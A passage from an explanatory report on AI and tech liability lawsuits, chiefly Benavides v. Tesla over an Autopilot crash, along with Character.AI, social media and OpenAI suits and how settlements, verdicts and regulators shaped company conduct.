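The threat of lawsuits has the least influence on claims about catastrophic risk, because users who have not been hurt cannot sue for injury. California's and New York's AI safety laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, but only the attorney general can punish a false statement in the framework, and developers can still choose vague commitments over precise ones.

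## What have AI companies done when sued so far?

Few lawsuits over deaths or injuries linked to AI have ended. Character.AI and Google have settled privately, and OpenAI is still contesting the cases against it. Tesla has settled some cases and fought others. In 2025 it lost the trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot, software that steered its cars and controlled their speed while the driver was supposed to watch the road. The plaintiffs spent about 17 months seeking evidence that Tesla said it did not have, made a formal settlement offer that Tesla refused, and asked the court to make Tesla pay their lawyers' fees.

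### The crash and the missing data

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him. Her family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022, and a federal court in Miami combined the two cases. The family and Angulo settled separately with McGee.

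The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes a dispute over data from a Tesla crash. When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally packs the camera footage and other data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers under two identifiers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any crash video it had, and Tesla said it had nothing more to hand over.

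According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot when they recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. In October 2024, he found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. He also found a record showing that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

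Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. It called its failure to find the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and its lawyer Joel Smith later described the company as "clumsy". The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the evidence. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete its copy. The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment in their favour, or at least to treat it as proven that Autopilot was defective.

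Bloom refused both requests on 14 April 2025. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data deliberately, and the plaintiffs had it three months before trial. She ruled that Tesla had been negligent and ordered it to pay the lawyers' and experts' fees for recovering and testing the data. This penalty only reimbursed the plaintiffs for money they had spent, and Tesla would not have owed it if their expert had found nothing.

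The dispute probably cost Tesla more at trial. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute likely had a "significant impact on the verdict". In a different Florida case, Judge Michael Robinson found in October 2025 that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two discovery orders, Electrek reported.

Each side thought the snapshot helped its own case, so it did not bring their estimates together, which is how discovery in theory helps cases settle. The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 mph is less than two seconds and about 1.3 seconds from impact. Smith told the jury that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him.

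People suing over a chatbot may have no equivalent of the car's computer, so they would have to depend on the developer's own search. Even people suing over cars may be losing this option. Greentheonly says Tesla has tightened access to crash data and that he could not repeat what he did.

### The refused offer

On 30 May 2025, about six weeks before the trial was due to start, the plaintiffs formally offered to settle for $60m. Tesla countered with a lower sum and a non-disclosure agreement, according to Electrek's *Tesla kept its promise not to settle*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had once promised never to settle an unjust case, but the counter-offer shows that the company was willing to settle this one at some price.

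Angulo and Neima Benavides, Naibel's sister, said they had turned down "a lot of money". They knew the case would be hard to win, but they wanted the public to know how Tesla had treated them. Secrecy seems to have been part of the disagreement, although nobody has disclosed how much Tesla offered. Florida bars non-disclosure terms from formal settlement offers, so refusing Tesla's offer, which included one, probably did not expose them to its legal fees.

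Tesla had 30 days to accept the plaintiffs' offer. In June, very probably within that period, Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. But she let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design and warnings were defective and whether Tesla should pay punitive damages, Fortune (2025) reported. Tesla still did not accept the offer, even though it knew that punitive damages could make the award far larger than compensation alone.

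Tesla's refusal could have seemed reasonable at the time. The company had won two California trials over Autopilot in 2023, and earlier in 2025 a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages in a similar case over the death of Jeremy Banner. Leaving aside legal costs and the effect on other suits, paying $60m to avoid a $243m verdict makes sense only if the chance of that verdict exceeds about 25%.

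### The verdict and the claim for fees

On 1 August 2025 the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129m and found Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share $42.6m. The jury also awarded $200m in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243m. Insurance Journal (2026) described the verdict as the first by a federal jury over a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

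The plaintiffs' lawyers then asked the court to make Tesla pay their fees from 30 May onwards. Their request made the $60m offer public for the first time, according to a separate Insurance Journal article. Florida's offer rule allows plaintiffs to recover fees if the judgment is at least 25% higher than the offer the defendant refused. If the court treats the $60m as one sum, the threshold is $75m, less than a third of what the jury awarded. If the two plaintiffs had each offered to accept $30m, each would need $37.5m, well below the roughly $120m each would receive if they split the punitive damages evenly.

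The plaintiffs could still lose their claim to fees if an appeals court removes the punitive damages. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, but they disagree about which figure to multiply. Tesla multiplies only its own share, which would bring the total to $172m, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The plaintiffs multiply the full $129m, which would allow up to $387m, so the jury's $200m would stand. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of the compensation.

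| Outcome on punitive damages | Tesla's total bill | Above the $75m threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award stands | $243m | Yes |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation | About $170m | Yes |
| Equal to Tesla's share | About $85m | Yes |
| No punitive damages | About $43m | No |

No ruling on the fees appears to have been reported. Tesla could also challenge the offer's wording. In another case, a federal judge in the Southern District of Florida concluded that a party could not recover fees under the same Florida statute because her settlement proposal was unenforceable.

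The fees are a small part of what Tesla risked by refusing to settle. Even a $10m fee award would add only about 4% to a $243m judgment. That fits the evidence from New Jersey, where a strong offer rule had its clearest effects on small cases. The possibility of punitive damages gave Tesla a much stronger reason to settle than the offer rule did, but Tesla still refused.

### The arguments on appeal

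Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee deserved all the blame, the car was not defective, and references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom held that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July, and there appears to have been no decision since.

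The main dispute on liability is whether the car should have had safeguards that were uncommon in 2019. The plaintiffs named three:

- software that would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
- a camera that checked whether he was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla answer that these features were not standard and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that braking for off-road objects can cause other crashes. They argue that the verdict would punish a company for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and so discourage manufacturers from adding any. The plaintiffs argued at trial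 that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it had not designed the system. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, also blames Tesla's misrepresentations of what Autopilot could do.

The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Florida law does not allow punitive damages when a manufacturer followed industry standards, when it took steps to reduce the risk, or when someone else was mainly to blame. A chatbot developer could use the last two arguments almost unchanged. OpenAI, for example, could point to its crisis-line messages and, in the suits over shootings, blame the attacker. A ruling for Tesla on these grounds would weaken claims for punitive damages against AI developers in Florida's federal courts and so reduce what developers would pay to settle cases there.

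The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed a brief supporting Tesla. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill would have limited manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

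### Tesla's settlements before and after the verdict

Tesla was settling lawsuits over deaths before it lost in Miami. It settled one in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit* (Sri) reports that it reached a confidential settlement over Banner's death in July 2025, days before the Miami trial began. A court had ruled out punitive damages in the Banner case, but Tesla faced them in Miami.

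Tesla continued to settle cases after the verdict. Reuters' *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company reached confidential deals over two fatal California crashes. One concerned a 15-year-old boy whose family's trial was about a month away. Schreiber, who also represented that family, had told Thadani and Siddiqui that he planned to ask the jury for more than $1bn. By February 2026 Tesla had settled at least four Autopilot cases since the verdict, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

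Two more settlements followed in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first was over the death of Johna Story, 71. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, hit and killed her in 2023 after she got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around a crash. Her daughter's lawyer said the case had recently settled, and neither side disclosed the terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

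The second arose from the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire truck on a California motorway in February 2023. His family said he had trusted Autopilot because of what Tesla and Musk claimed about it. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the owner's manual and in the car. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria held that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and that the family could sue over Musk's statements, including his claim that a car using it was "probably better" than a human driver. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* describes the ruling and the confidential settlement Tesla reached in September 2026, less than two months before trial.

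Electrek noted that Chhabria dismissed the family's separate claim that Tesla had concealed facts. Tesla's statements in that case exposed it to more risk than its omissions did, which gives companies a reason to say less. But the Miami jury held Tesla liable partly for inadequate warnings, which gives companies a reason to disclose risks. Bloom had already dismissed the misrepresentation claim in the Miami case, yet the jury still heard Musk's statements as evidence. An exaggerated safety claim can therefore help make a developer liable even when nobody can sue over the claim itself.

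It is tempting to conclude that the verdict frightened Tesla into settling. The numbers point weakly in that direction. Before the verdict, Tesla had taken three Autopilot cases to juries and settled at least four others. Since then it has settled at least six and does not appear to have let a jury decide another. But these counts are small and incomplete, and there are other explanations:

- Trial dates were approaching. Tesla settled with the Mendoza family 16 months after Chhabria's ruling but less than two months before the trial, so the ruling alone did not make it settle.
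- The verdict may have changed the plaintiffs' expectations as well as Tesla's, and a plaintiff who expects more is harder to settle with.
- Tesla may have chosen to fight the Miami case because the driver was so clearly at fault, and settled later cases because they were harder to defend.

Because the terms are secret, outsiders also cannot check whether Tesla paid more after the verdict than before it. A better test would compare similar cases with trial dates before and after August 2025, but that would require the settlement amounts. The trial made much evidence public, including the crash video and hours of testimony. Later plaintiffs can use this material, so Tesla should gain less from their silence. In August 2025, shareholders in Texas also cited the verdict in a suit accusing Tesla of misleading them about its self-driving technology.

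### Why Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot"

Tesla changed what it told drivers, but mainly because of a regulator. In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising. Tesla's website had described a system that could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla then replaced the term "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

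An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025, while the Miami trial was under way. On 16 December the DMV adopted the judge's finding that both names were misleading and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" or have its licence to sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the term in its California marketing, and the California DMV confirmed on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company would avoid the suspension.

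Tesla went further than the DMV's order required by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. At about the same time, it stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment of $8,000 and began charging $99 a month. Electrek (2026) pointed out that ending Autopilot steered drivers towards that subscription. The timing suggests that the order explains the change of name, and that this commercial motive may explain why Tesla dropped the whole product. The verdict is a less likely cause, since Tesla was still using the name more than four months later.

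The DMV's case also produced a more accurate claim, because "(Supervised)" indicates a specific limit of the system. The DMV did not have to find a driver who had relied on the old name, but private plaintiffs have a harder time. Tesla is asking the Ninth Circuit to break up a class action by buyers of Full Self-Driving, arguing that nothing proves they all saw the statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. One buyer, Marc Dobin, won a $10,600 refund in private arbitration in June 2025, but only for himself.

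### Character.AI and Google

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, along with four other suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability. Garcia's trial was due in November 2026, ten months later, whereas Tesla has often settled in the last few weeks before trial.

Discovery was far from complete. Judge Conway had let Garcia's main claims proceed less than eight months earlier, and families had filed some of the other suits only in September 2025. None of the five suits had reached summary judgment or trial, the stages at which internal documents usually become public. The complaints and Conway's ruling are public, but the suits do not appear to have revealed any of Character.AI's internal safety tests. Garcia could not read all of her son's conversations, and she told a Senate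 committee in September 2025 that the company had called his last messages confidential trade secrets.

Character.AI had announced its main safety changes before it settled:

- On 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued, it described new measures that included a pop-up directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line.
- In December 2024, days after a suit by two Texas families, it announced a separate model for teenagers with stricter limits on romantic and sexual content.
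- On 29 October 2025 it said that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November.

The last change went further than most families could have expected from a court, and the pending suits very probably contributed to it. But the company was under other pressure too. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information from it in September, and the day before the announcement, senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The settlement cannot have caused the change unless the parties were already negotiating, and nobody outside the case knows whether it requires the company to keep the ban.

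Character.AI still faced a government lawsuit after settling with the families. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company on 8 January 2026, a day after the parties told the court in Florida that they had settled. The suit alleges that Character.AI endangered children and misled the public about safety.

### The social media trials

The suits over social media addiction offer a rare comparison of how companies respond to the same plaintiff. Thousands of families and school districts have sued Meta (Instagram), Google (YouTube), TikTok and Snap (Snapchat), alleging that they designed their apps to keep children hooked. The first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman who had started using the apps as a child. Snap settled with her about a week before jury selection in January 2026, and TikTok settled just before jury selection began, both on confidential terms.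 Meta and Google went to trial.

On 25 March the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages, with Meta owing $4.2m of the total and Google $1.8m. Both companies said they would appeal. The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375m in a suit by the state, which accused it of misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children.

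By settling, Snap and TikTok avoided having their executives questioned in front of that jury, while Mark Zuckerberg had to testify for Meta. But this does not show that settling was cheaper, because the amounts they paid are not publicly known, the evidence against each company differed, and Snap and TikTok remained defendants in many other suits. A company's general attitude to lawsuits may not explain these choices. In the same month, Google settled over Character.AI, in which its role was indirect, and went to trial over YouTube, its own product.

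Meta settled with the states in August 2026, after the trial in Oakland had made its research and its lawyers' edits public, so Meta had much less to gain from secrecy. The settlement is public, and a court can enforce it. Besides the $18bn and the independent audits, it limits teenagers' use of Meta's apps. No known private settlement has public terms of this kind.

Other potential plaintiffs can also use a public settlement to estimate what a case might be worth. Two months later, eight states sued OpenAI, making many allegations similar to those against Meta. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the Meta settlement "may have only whetted the appetite" of state attorneys general. A company that expects a public settlement to attract more lawsuits has a reason to settle privately, but it can rarely do so with a state.

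### OpenAI and the record so far

OpenAI does not appear to have settled any of the suits over deaths and injuries, but it has changed ChatGPT while contesting them. It added parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model at issue in the first San Francisco suits, from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The suits may have hastened these changes.

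| Case | Stage reached | What became public | What changed in the product or the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Verdict of $243m, appeal pending | Crash video, testimony and the refused $60m offer | Tesla later dropped "Autopilot", mainly because of a regulator's order |
| Mendoza family v. Tesla | Settled less than two months before trial | Ruling on the "Autopilot" name and Musk's statements, but not the terms | No change announced with the settlement |
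| Garcia and four others v. Character.AI and Google | Settled during or before discovery | Complaints and early rulings, but not the terms | Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for under-18s |
| Los Angeles social media case, Snap and TikTok | Settled just before trial | Complaint, but not the terms | No change announced with the settlements |
| Los Angeles social media case, Meta and Google | Verdict of $6m | Internal documents and executives' testimony | The verdict required payment, not a redesign |
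| States v. Meta | Settled during trial | Meta's research, its lawyers' edits and the settlement terms | Court-enforced limits on teenagers' use, with an outside auditor |
| Suits over deaths and injuries v. OpenAI | Pending | Complaints, and one attacker's chats that a judge has ordered released | Parental controls added and GPT-4o withdrawn while the suits were pending |
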